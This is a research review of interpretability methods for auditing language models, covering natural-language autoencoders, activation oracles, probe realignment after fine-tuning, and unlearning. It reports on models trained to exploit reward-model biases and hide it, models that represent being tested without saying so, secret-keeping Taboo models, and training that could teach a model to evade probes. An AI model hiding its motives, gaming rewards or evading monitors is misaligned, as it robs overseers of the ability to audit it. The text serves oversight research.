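Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy rose from 83% to 86% during training. They also tested whether a description corresponds to something the model uses. In a description of Claude planning a rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half of the time, the model ended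 the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training data included documents about an invented academic paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Researchers then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent investigated the model and won if it discovered the common cause of these habits. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder won 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents that had only other tools.

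The autoencoder had trained only on generic text, so it was not simply retrieving the incriminating documents from its own training data. But the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Success also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. One that read activations two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to try, as the researchers did from earlier work.

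In another use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model represents a situation as a test when its output doesn't mention one. They read descriptions at 50 random positions per transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's output never mentioned a test. The share rose and fell as expected when they altered the activations or made the prompts more realistic.

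Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to these changes just as a belief about being tested would. The objection seems right, because the measurements show that the activations distinguish tests from ordinary use but don't establish that "belief" correctly describes the difference.

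Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and its researchers rely more on general themes than on individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several positions.

### Does the score depend on each claim?

A high reconstruction score applies to a whole description. To find out whether it depends on a particular claim, Dingeto changes that claim and leaves the rest of the description alone. The claim's grounding is the resulting fall in the score:

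grounding of claim c = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

A claim counts as grounded if the fall exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. Grounding shows only whether the reconstructor relies on the wording, not whether the claim is true.

Both cases occur in the sandbox story about Mia. The table compares the descriptions for the ordinary model and the one with decodability supervision. The numbers are drops in score.

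| Slot | Ordinary model (r = 0.94) | Supervised model (r = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia, true, 0.01 | Mia, true, 0.33 |
| Place | market, false, 0.10 | forest, true, 0.32 |
| Object | mirror, false, 0.11 | compass, true, 0.33 |
| Activity | paint, false, 0.14 | juggle, true, 0.00 |
| Ending | shell, false, 0.00 | acorn, false, 0.00 |

The first description has a score of 0.94 although four of its five claims are false. Replacing "market" with another place lowers the score to about 0.84, so the reconstructor relies on a false word. It relies even more on "paint", although the story doesn't mention the activity until after the reading point. The name, the only true claim, hardly affects the score. In the second description, the reconstructor relies on the three true claims about the earlier part of the story. "Juggle" is also true, but only by luck, and changing it doesn't affect the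 score.

Dingeto applied the same test to a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The average reconstruction score was 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Changing the remaining claims had little effect on the score, which doesn't show that they were false.

The 2% is also a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control on topics that the activations did encode, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7–8%, which is still low. The results also depend on which model edits the claims. One language model that Dingeto tried changed more than the intended claim in nearly a third of cases, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The published figures come from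 an editor whose changes were valid 99.3% of the time.

The score seems to depend mostly on the gist of the description. Paraphrasing lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Probes on the same activations were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing specifics are absent from the activation, but the probe results show only that a linear probe cannot read them at that layer. Some may become readable at later layers. When Dingeto applied the model's output step to the activations, the correct value for a false claim was among the top 50 words in 0.6% of cases at the layer the verbalizer reads and in 10.1% near the end of the model.

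### False wording that only the reconstructor understands

The market and the mirror are examples of what Dingeto calls private codes. Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they can develop a convention that differs from English. For instance, the verbalizer might write "market" whenever the activation carries "forest", and the reconstructor might learn to turn "market" back into the forest activation. The reconstruction would then be excellent even though the stated place was always false.

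Such codes appeared in all five ordinary sandbox runs, across two scenarios. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

To check that these were conventions between the two networks, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. With it, the grounded share in the slots with codes fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse at its task. An auditor can make the same swap on a real autoencoder but must train another reconstructor.

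Evidence for private codes outside the sandbox is mixed. Reconstruction declined only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, so the verbalizer is unlikely to encode information in word order or style. This is weaker evidence against the sandbox kind of code, because a paraphrase that keeps the claim "Mia is at the market" also keeps the false word. On Pythia-160M, 48% of the words stated for an ordinary version were grounded but only 6% were true, which resembles the pattern in the sandbox codes.

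### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

A false description can score well even without a private code. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction proves only that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, not that it accurately describes what the activation represents. For example, a description that names the wrong king of the right Korean dynasty might still distinguish an activation from thousands of others.

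*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor as the judge. The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim edited in, the original won 60.2% of the time across 35 cases. That is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, with a standard error of 6.7 points.

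Training rewards a description for leading back to one activation, and never compares it with a nearly identical false one. The experiment fits this explanation, but it is small and assumes the verbalizer's original description is true. If the original already contained false claims, adding another might make little difference. Denamganaï also had an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning. This had almost no effect, so private wording is unlikely to explain the result.

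False or unsupported claims are common in these descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into claims and check each against the source text in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). For four released autoencoders, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but its description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

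The same descriptions were still useful. A model that saw only the description picked the correct continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The 76–93% may also overstate the error rate, because a correct claim about the model's plans would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention them.

Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant on Claude models. The difference may come from the models or from how each group counted claims, but neither group found that better reconstruction made descriptions more truthful.

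Lek and colleagues propose a fix for a flaw in the objective, which can fail to reward a correct but incomplete description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four unit vectors: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). A description correctly says "horizontal", and the reconstructor has to output one unit vector. If it guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation is "right" and 4 when it is "left", an average of 2. Without the description, the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description rules out half of the possibilities but doesn't lower the average error, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

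In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor, so the verbalizer earns a reward for it. On the three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims and writing defects. But its reward still depends on predicting activations, not on agreement with the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can reward unsupported wording.

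### Verbalizers on models with a secret word

Despite these problems, verbalizers can find content that the text doesn't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied released verbalizers to 12 Taboo models, though the verbalizers had been trained only on the original versions of these models. Their descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of positions.

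A verbalizer could score well by guessing from the surrounding text, so the researchers compared models with different secrets on identical text. The verbalizer's descriptions named the model's own secret 12–25% of the time and another model's secret at most 2.8% of the time. The difference must come from the activations, since the text was the same.

These percentages are easier to achieve than discovery in a real audit, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice "moon" among all the other words in the descriptions, many of them false. Repetition across positions should help, but reading every position takes a lot of computation, at about 130 generated tokens per description. Reading only 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the structure of the chat, found at least one relevant description 96% as often as reading them all, compared with 59%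 for random positions. However, the researchers chose those places using transcripts in which they already knew which descriptions were relevant.

### Blind spots in activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, and the question can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question shifted scores by about ten percentage points. They consider an unprompted mention stronger evidence than a prompted one, because an oracle asked about Russian could guess a plausible reply.

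*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows that an oracle's training can also make it miss what the auditor is looking for. The researchers trained oracles on activations from different models and asked each oracle to name the secret word. These are the results for models that gave hints and had been fine-tuned only on secret-word data.

| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Secret words named correctly |
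|---|---|
| The base model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

The oracle trained on the audited model was the worst at detecting its secret. It had trouble with that particular concept rather than with the model as a whole. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A plausible reason is that an oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was present in all the training activations but the correct answers didn't mention it. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

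The researchers conclude that linear probes could still read the concept even where the oracle failed to name it. The probes were over 98% accurate on the audited models, but they were fitted and tested on activations from the same 20 fine-tuned models. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have recognised the individual models instead of the concept. The probes also succeeded on unrelated prompts, which fits that explanation.

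They also fitted probes on models trained with one recipe and tested them on models trained with another, and report that the probes transferred across many conditions. This is better evidence because the probes can be tested on different models from the ones they were fitted on. But models with the same secret also shared training conversations, so the probes might still be detecting traces of those conversations.

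A check without labels avoids this problem. The researchers subtracted the base model's average activation from each fine-tuned model's average and used the model's output step to list the words closest to the difference. The secret word ranked high when models were giving hints. It was harder to find on unrelated prompts and in models that refused, where some results were close to those with shuffled labels. Together with the base oracle's 94%, this is good evidence that the secret is readable when a model is giving hints, but it is much less certain that the secret is readable all the time.

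The probes on the oracles' own activations used a similar split, so they have the same weakness. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from a few middle layers raised the probability it gave to the secret word, which is better evidence that the oracles had learned not to name it.

An oracle trained on the base model seems safer for auditing than one trained on the audited model. It is unclear whether the same is true of natural-language autoencoders. The one in Anthropic's auditing game started as a copy of the audited model, and its output still mentioned that model's hidden motive.

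### Using a probe to check what a verbalizer proposes

An auditor can use the verbalizer to propose candidates, then fit a probe for each one on separate labelled texts.

Suppose the descriptions yield 40 candidates, of which 10 are correct. If the probes confirm 80% of correct candidates and 5% of false ones, they confirm 8 correct candidates and on average 1.5 false ones, which raises the share of correct candidates from 25% to about 84%. With 400 candidates and the same 10 correct ones, the probes would confirm about 20 false candidates, so the auditor also needs a way to limit the number of candidates, such as keeping only claims that recur at several positions.

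Dingeto tested a verbalizer on a version of Pythia-160M trained to keep 64 listed words readable. Of the words the verbalizer stated, 44% were correct, compared with 6% on the control version. It found 29% of the words that were present, compared with 7% on the control. A fresh probe set to find the same share of words had a precision of about 80%, so the activation contained information that the verbalizer did not state. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for true statements did not close the gap between the verbalizer and the probe.

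Dingeto also showed that someone can word a false description so that it scores well, and that a probe could still detect the false claim when the content was readable.

Some proposals are difficult to check with a probe. An auditor can collect texts by native Russian speakers and by others to check "the user is a native Russian speaker", but for "the model is exploiting known errors in reward models", it is unclear what the labelled examples would be, and, as with a Taboo word, a single model provides no contrast. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other evidence in such cases, including searches of the training data and changes to the activations that should alter the model's behaviour if the description is right.

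## How ordinary further training makes probes outdated or removes content

An auditor who uses a probe to check a verbalizer's claims fits that probe to one version of one model. Developers keep compressing their models to make them cheaper to run, fine-tuning them for particular customers and training them to refuse more requests. After such an update, the old probe may score close to chance.

A frozen probe can fail after further training for two reasons. The probe may be outdated, meaning the model still holds the content but represents it differently, or the content may be lost, in which case a new probe trained on the updated model fails too. The frozen probe's score can be the same in both cases, but repairing the probe helps only if the model still holds the content. An auditor who mistakes an outdated probe for lost content may wrongly conclude that the model has forgotten something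 dangerous.

### Comparing three probes

To tell an outdated probe from removed content, the auditor runs the same held-out texts through the updated model and scores three probes on them. The frozen probe shows whether there is a problem. A fresh probe, fitted on the new activations with labelled texts, shows whether the content is still readable. A realigned probe is the frozen probe applied after converting the new activations into the old model's format, which requires no new labels.

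| Frozen | Realigned | Fresh | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The update made little difference to this probe |
| Fails | Works | Works | The probe is outdated |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The probe is outdated, and the texts used for realignment were too few or unsuitable |
| Fails | Works | Fails | The fresh probe had too few labelled examples |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | This kind of probe can no longer read the content at this reading point |

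Realignment usually relies on an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector.

1. The auditor collects texts that are not in the test set. They don't need labels.
2. The auditor runs each text through both the old and the new model and saves the activation at the same reading point. Each text gives a pair, h_old and h_new.
3. An algorithm finds the matrix A and vector c that minimise the average of ‖h_old − (A h_new + c)‖² over all pairs.
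4. For each test text, the auditor computes A h_new + c and applies the old probe to it, with w and b unchanged.

The earlier probe for texts about medicines had w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and gave a text with activation (1.5, 0.5) a probability of 0.88. Suppose an update rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (h₁, h₂) becomes (−h₂, h₁). The text's activation is now (−0.5, 1.5), its score is −3.0, and the frozen probe gives it a probability of 0.05. The fitted map undoes the rotation, and the probability returns to 0.88.

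A little algebra explains the less obvious rows of the table. The realigned probe's score is

w · (A h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw) · h_new + (w · c + b)

Applying the old probe w after a linear map A from the new model's activations to the old model's is equivalent to using a linear probe on the new activations with weights Aᵀw. If this realigned probe works, the content is linearly readable in the new model, and a fresh linear probe that fails probably needs more data. When A is fitted by ordinary least squares, the realigned probe's score is also the best linear prediction of the old probe's score on the texts used to fit A. If hardly any of those texts contain the content, there is little data for learning how to map it.

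### Which updates make probes outdated

Duan tested four monitors on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to measure how often frozen probes fail after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Three were LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. One adapter taught general instruction-following, one taught refusals, and one taught the model to rewrite text without personal information. Three more merged these adapters into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a refusal adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

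Each test combined a model, a monitor, an update, one of six layers and one of five probes fitted on different subsamples of the training data. This would have given 2,880 tests, but three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and an operational failure as an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

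| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

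The gap between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact definition of a big drop. With any threshold from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization overall and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan argues that this is because quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the developer serves the model.

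Duan also calls QLoRA especially damaging. The table is weaker evidence for this, because the QLoRA row covers only a refusal adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three adapters with different purposes. The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because the five probes in each setting are counted as independent but share most of their training data.

The monitors differed even more than the updates suggest.

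| Monitor | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompts | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests versus safe lookalikes (refusal-compliance) | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% | 0% |

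These rates include quantized models, but only 16 of the experiment's 768 big drops followed quantization. Each monitor had 420 cells with fine-tuning, so between 82% and 86% of the privacy probes had a big drop after fine-tuning, and 43% fell below 0.70. The privacy probes also started closer to 0.70 than the other probes.

AUC alone would understate the damage. The high-stakes monitor's AUC fell by only 0.014 in the median cell, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

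Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they detect small details, such as a phone number in otherwise identical text, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than broad themes. Some of the fine-tuning also targeted personal information directly. But training a behaviour doesn't always disturb the matching monitor. Three of the seven updates taught refusals, yet the refusal-compliance monitor remained the most stable.

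That stability may not carry over to other training runs. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the same XSTest prompts. Standard probes became clearly outdated after refusal fine-tuning, though not after quantization alone. The two studies' results match on quantization, but an auditor can't assume from Duan's result that a refusal monitor will still work after refusal training.

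The same study tested probes that read an activation's similarity to those of a set of reference texts, called anchors, instead of the activation itself. Rotating the whole activation space does not change these similarities if the anchors are also run through the updated model. After refusal fine-tuning, the best-performing group of these probes lost between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points on average on the larger model and less than 5 on the smaller one.

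### Evidence that the content survives fine-tuning

In 42 cells, Duan also fitted fresh probes on the updated models. These probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the performance that the frozen probes had lost. For example, if a frozen probe's AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a fresh probe that recovered 98.1% of the loss would have an AUC of about 0.948. So the frozen probes were mostly outdated, and the content they had detected was still in the models.

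Duan then tried realignment in 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe was not outdated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass by climbing back to 0.71. But the realigned probes returned to about their original AUCs, with 0.853 to 0.861 for privacy (0.855 before the updates) and 0.954 to 0.958 for harmful prompts (0.951 before).

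As controls, Duan replaced the fitted map with a random rotation and, separately, fitted a map after shuffling the pairs so that each new activation was paired with an old one from a different text. Both made the probes worse, so it is unlikely that just any map would have helped. The experiment covers two fairly small models, and all the fine-tuning used adapters, so it doesn't show what happens after heavier training.

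Realignment requires activations from both versions of the model, which outside auditors may be unable to get. If the developer has deleted the old version or shares only the new one, the auditor has to collect labels and fit a new probe.

Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by how much damage an update was expected to cause them, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original scores. For types of update missing from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup of past averages. On a model the predictor had not seen, its advantage over the lookup fell to 0.026, below the 0.05 that Duan had set as a meaningful margin. The predictor could help auditors decide which probes to check first, but they would still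 need to check them.

### Continued training in the sandbox

Adapters change a finished model by a limited amount. Dingeto tested a harder case, in which the small sandbox models continued training. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. Probes also failed in all six transfers between models trained from different random starting points, which need not use the same directions for the same content.

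An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs restored the original performance in all nine cases. Each activation has 256 entries, so fitting the map means estimating 257 numbers for each entry of the old activation, and 7,000 pairs are plenty for that. Models with thousands of entries per activation would need many more pairs or a more restricted map.

Dingeto also restricted the map to find out what kind of change had occurred. A pure rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, recovered about half of the lost performance. The rest required a change that also stretches or skews the space, along between 16 and 64 directions. Changes along only one or four directions recovered almost nothing, so a developer can't expect to repair a probe by correcting a single shifted direction. However, this breakdown comes from three pairs of models. Only one pair compares an earlier and a later version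 of the same model, while the other two compare different starting points.

### When a fresh probe fails too

In Dingeto's sandbox, one training objective also removed content that probes could previously read. It trains the target model itself, pulling each activation towards the version that the reconstructor rebuilds from the verbalizer's description. A developer might hope this would make the descriptions more faithful by bringing the activations into agreement with them. Dingeto found that content was lost at every strength tried and whatever the initialization. Fresh probes lost accuracy too, making this a clear case of lost content rather than just outdated probes.

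This happens because a reconstruction leaves out information. Suppose an activation has one entry for a story's topic and one for its place, where +1 means forest and −1 means market. If the description conveys only the topic, the reconstructor's best estimate for the place entry is the average, 0. Pulling the activation towards the reconstruction then shrinks the place entry for both kinds of story. If each step removes 10% of the difference, +1 and −1 become about +0.12 and −0.12 after 20 steps.

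In this example the sign still distinguishes forest from market, so the information would survive in principle. In a real activation, other variation can easily hide a difference that small. The experiment shows that newly trained linear probes can no longer recover the information, which is a weaker claim than Dingeto's conclusion that the information is gone.

The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, did not change, so a developer who watched only the usual measures of performance would have seen nothing wrong. The lack of change isn't surprising for the place and the object, since nothing in the stories after the reading point depends on them.

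Few developers would train a production model on such an unusual objective, but ordinary fine-tuning also erodes content that was deliberately kept readable during earlier training.

### Readability over the course of training

Further training can also change whether a model reports something that a probe could already read. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked this during the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They showed the model nine numbered sentences and added a fixed vector to the activations of every word in one of them. They asked the model which sentence had been altered, and fitted a fresh linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

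| Version of the model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

On the untrained model, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. A network with random weights carries traces of the altered sentence to later positions, so a high probe score is not evidence that training taught the model anything about the content.

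The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had to answer without examples. The added vector was also four times as long as a typical activation. With a vector of typical length, the probe scored 18.3% before training and 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's also depends heavily on the setting. When the researchers altered layer 6 instead of the first layer, the released model answered correctly 37.7% of the time, and the probe scored 83.1%.

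Rubin and colleagues also found that a frozen probe can fail even when the model has not changed. In networks with random weights, frozen probes scored 20.6–28.9% on new numbered sentences and 11.1–12.2% when the researchers removed the numbering. An auditor who compares a probe's scores before and after an update should therefore keep the text format the same.

The best evidence on later stages of training concerns membership, meaning whether a given text was in a model's training data. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) first fitted probes for membership on released models. The best AUC was 0.78 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.61 for two Tulu 3 training datasets. A classifier using only the words scored well below 0.78 on the Qwen2-7B test. But the members in that test are older than the non-members, so the probe may partly detect when a text was written.

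The researchers then measured how training changes two quantities. The first is how much a fresh linear probe can predict about the next word of a reference text, beyond what word frequencies predict. The second is the same quantity with the model's own output step in place of the probe. To isolate the effect of including an example in training, they subtracted the change for examples left out (non-members) from the change for examples included (members). In one experiment on Qwen2-7B, the members were 64 mathematics problems and the non-members were 64 similar problems.

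| Extra change for members in late layers (nats) | Fine-tuning on written solutions | Reinforcement learning on final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readable by a fresh probe | +0.042 | +0.002 |
| Readable by the model's output step | +0.182 | +0.028 |

Fine-tuning made the solutions to the members (the problems used in training) easier to read by both routes, but mostly through the model's own output step. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers and a fixed answer format, left almost no trace specific to members. An attacker who guesses membership from how well the model predicts each solution had an AUC of 0.49 before training, 0.91 after two passes of fine-tuning, and 0.49 after a matched amount of reinforcement learning.

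The model's accuracy did change after reinforcement learning, rising from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and falling from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. The gap widened mostly because accuracy fell on non-members, and with 64 problems in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points. The result is suggestive, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't expect every change in behaviour to show up equally clearly in a probe's score.

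Dai and colleagues found a larger contrast when they rewarded models for reproducing the reference texts, a method for detecting whether a text was in the training data. The information available to the model's own output step fell by as much as 0.83 nats, while the information available to a newly trained probe never changed by more than 0.10 nats. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly, while representations change slowly.

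That study trains models on sequences generated by known rules, then fine-tunes them on sequences that omit some of those rules. It fits probes on sequences that follow the kept rules and tests them on sequences that follow the deleted ones. A high score means the model still represents the deleted rules, and in the same way as the kept ones. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model might still represent the deleted rules in a different form.

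### Unlearning judged by probes

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific content, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. Developers often judge it by the model's outputs, which can look the same whether the content was removed or only suppressed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tests several unlearning methods by training a new decoder for each layer of the unlearned model. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's output step and learns to produce the supposedly forgotten answers from that layer's activations. The researchers then score it on held-out questions. Across three standard benchmarks, they conclude that current methods mostly stop the output step from responding to the knowledge and leave the knowledge in the activations.

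These decoders write out whole answers, so they can find content that a multiple-choice test would miss. But they are trained on the kind of answers the model was supposed to forget, so some of their success could come from what they learn in that training. Testing them on held-out questions helps, provided the answers don't overlap with those used in training.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence from a simpler measurement. For the same input, activations before and after unlearning were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. This is weaker evidence than a successful probe, because two activations can be similar overall and still differ in the small part that carries one fact.

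A fresh probe may be accurate without showing whether training removed a behaviour. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, to stop a deceptive behaviour. Afterwards, fresh probes still distinguished two contrasting kinds of prompt with 93–99% accuracy, compared with 99% before. Because the prompts themselves differ, probes could do this on almost any working language model, so the result is little evidence of whether the tendency to deceive survives. The researchers also trained probes to predict which prompts had led the original model to give in. These performed barely above chance, with AUCs of at most 0.68 and 0.58, so the researchers concluded that these activations can't settle whether the tendency survives.

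In the same experiment, the researchers measured prompts along the direction that separated the two kinds in the original QwQ. At layer 56, further training moved the average position of the first kind from +176 to −171. A frozen probe using that direction could easily have given the opposite result, although a fresh probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly.

It is also hard to decide what score would count as forgetting. An experiment on image classifiers, rather than language models, illustrates the problem. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made a network forget one of ten image categories, then froze it and fitted a linear probe on all ten. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch without that category.

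| Image network | Output accuracy on the forgotten category | Probe accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Trained without the category | 0% | 45.1% |
| After unlearning with Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| After unlearning with SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |

Both unlearning methods succeeded completely when judged by outputs. But outputs don't reflect everything in a network's activations. If the output layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and z is a vector for which Wz = 0, then W(h + z) = Wh. The network can therefore carry z in its activations without changing its answers, and a probe can still read z.

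But the probe also reached 45.1% accuracy on the network that had never seen the category, far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. Features learned for other pictures help the probe recognise the missing category once it has labelled examples. The gap of about 30 points between 74.7% and 45.1% is therefore the evidence that Amnesiac left something behind. SCRUB appears to have left nothing behind by this test, but Yong and colleagues found by another measure that its activations on the forgotten pictures still differed considerably from those of retrained networks.

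An auditor of a language model needs the same kind of comparison, but retraining a large model without the content is usually too expensive. If the content came from a known round of fine-tuning, the auditor can instead compare the model with the version from before that round. If the model learned the content in pretraining, the auditor may have only smaller models trained with and without the content, and would have to argue that the large model behaves the same way.

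## Training a model so that chosen content stays readable

Decodability supervision rewards a model during training for keeping listed content readable by probes. Another training method penalises the model when a probe flags its behaviour, for example as harmful or dishonest. Critics argue that the second method teaches the model to evade the probe, which would leave auditors worse off.

### How decodability supervision works

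Dingeto's version, RECAP ("Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors"), attaches linear heads to the model during training. Each head makes predictions the same way a linear probe does, but training uses its errors to update the model's weights as well as the head's own. Dingeto applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, the small public model.

1. Choose the list, which was the top 8, 64 or 512 words in a ranking of content words.
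2. For each training text, have a program compute the right answers. These are which listed words occur in the last 64 tokens before the reading point, and which listed word, if any, stands eight tokens back.
3. Run the model on the text and let the heads predict these answers from the activation at layer 6.
4. Adjust the model and the heads together to reduce the combined loss.
5. After training, set the heads aside and fit fresh probes on texts that the model has not trained on.

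The combined loss is

L = L_LM + w · L_head(h, y)

L_LM is the usual next-word prediction loss, h is the activation, y is the set of right answers, and w sets how heavily the heads' loss is weighted. If the activation is the same whether or not the text contains "market", no head can detect the word. The model can reduce that part of the loss only by keeping some information about the word in the activation at the reading point.

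The correct answers come from the text, so the model cannot change them. By contrast, the sandbox objective that pulled activations towards their own reconstructions let the model reduce the loss by discarding content.

### The always-absent shortcut

Fresh probes are necessary because a head can reach a low loss without making anything readable. This happened when Dingeto used 512 words and an ordinary, unbalanced loss. The head learned to predict "absent" for every word, which is nearly always right for rare words, and fresh probes could not read the listed words.

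Suppose a word occurs in 1% of passages. A head that always gives it a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). A head that always gives it a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 0.056 nats. The second loss is 92% lower, even though neither head uses the activation.

Class balancing removes this reward by giving more weight to the rare positive cases. Dingeto multiplied their loss by the inverse of the word's frequency, capped at 100, which gives a weight of 100 for the word in the example. Always answering 0.01 now gives a loss of 4.6, while always answering 0.5 gives 1.4. The head can only get below 1.4 if the activations differ between passages with the word and passages without it. With balancing, fresh probes had AUCs of 0.97–0.99 across all 512 words.

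The unbalanced loss also failed for 64 words when the heads' weight, w, was 0.3 or lower. Fresh probes then reached only 0.79–0.81, about the level of a model trained without heads, compared with 0.95–0.97 at w = 1. Lowering w did much less harm when the task was to name the word eight tokens back, and fresh probes were still correct 95% of the time at w = 0.03. No single word is nearly always right in that task, so a head cannot do well by giving the same answer every time.

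### What readability costs

Dingeto continued pretraining Pythia-160M on 500 million tokens, with and without heads. All runs used the same data in the same order, so the difference in next-word loss measures how much the heads worsen next-word prediction.

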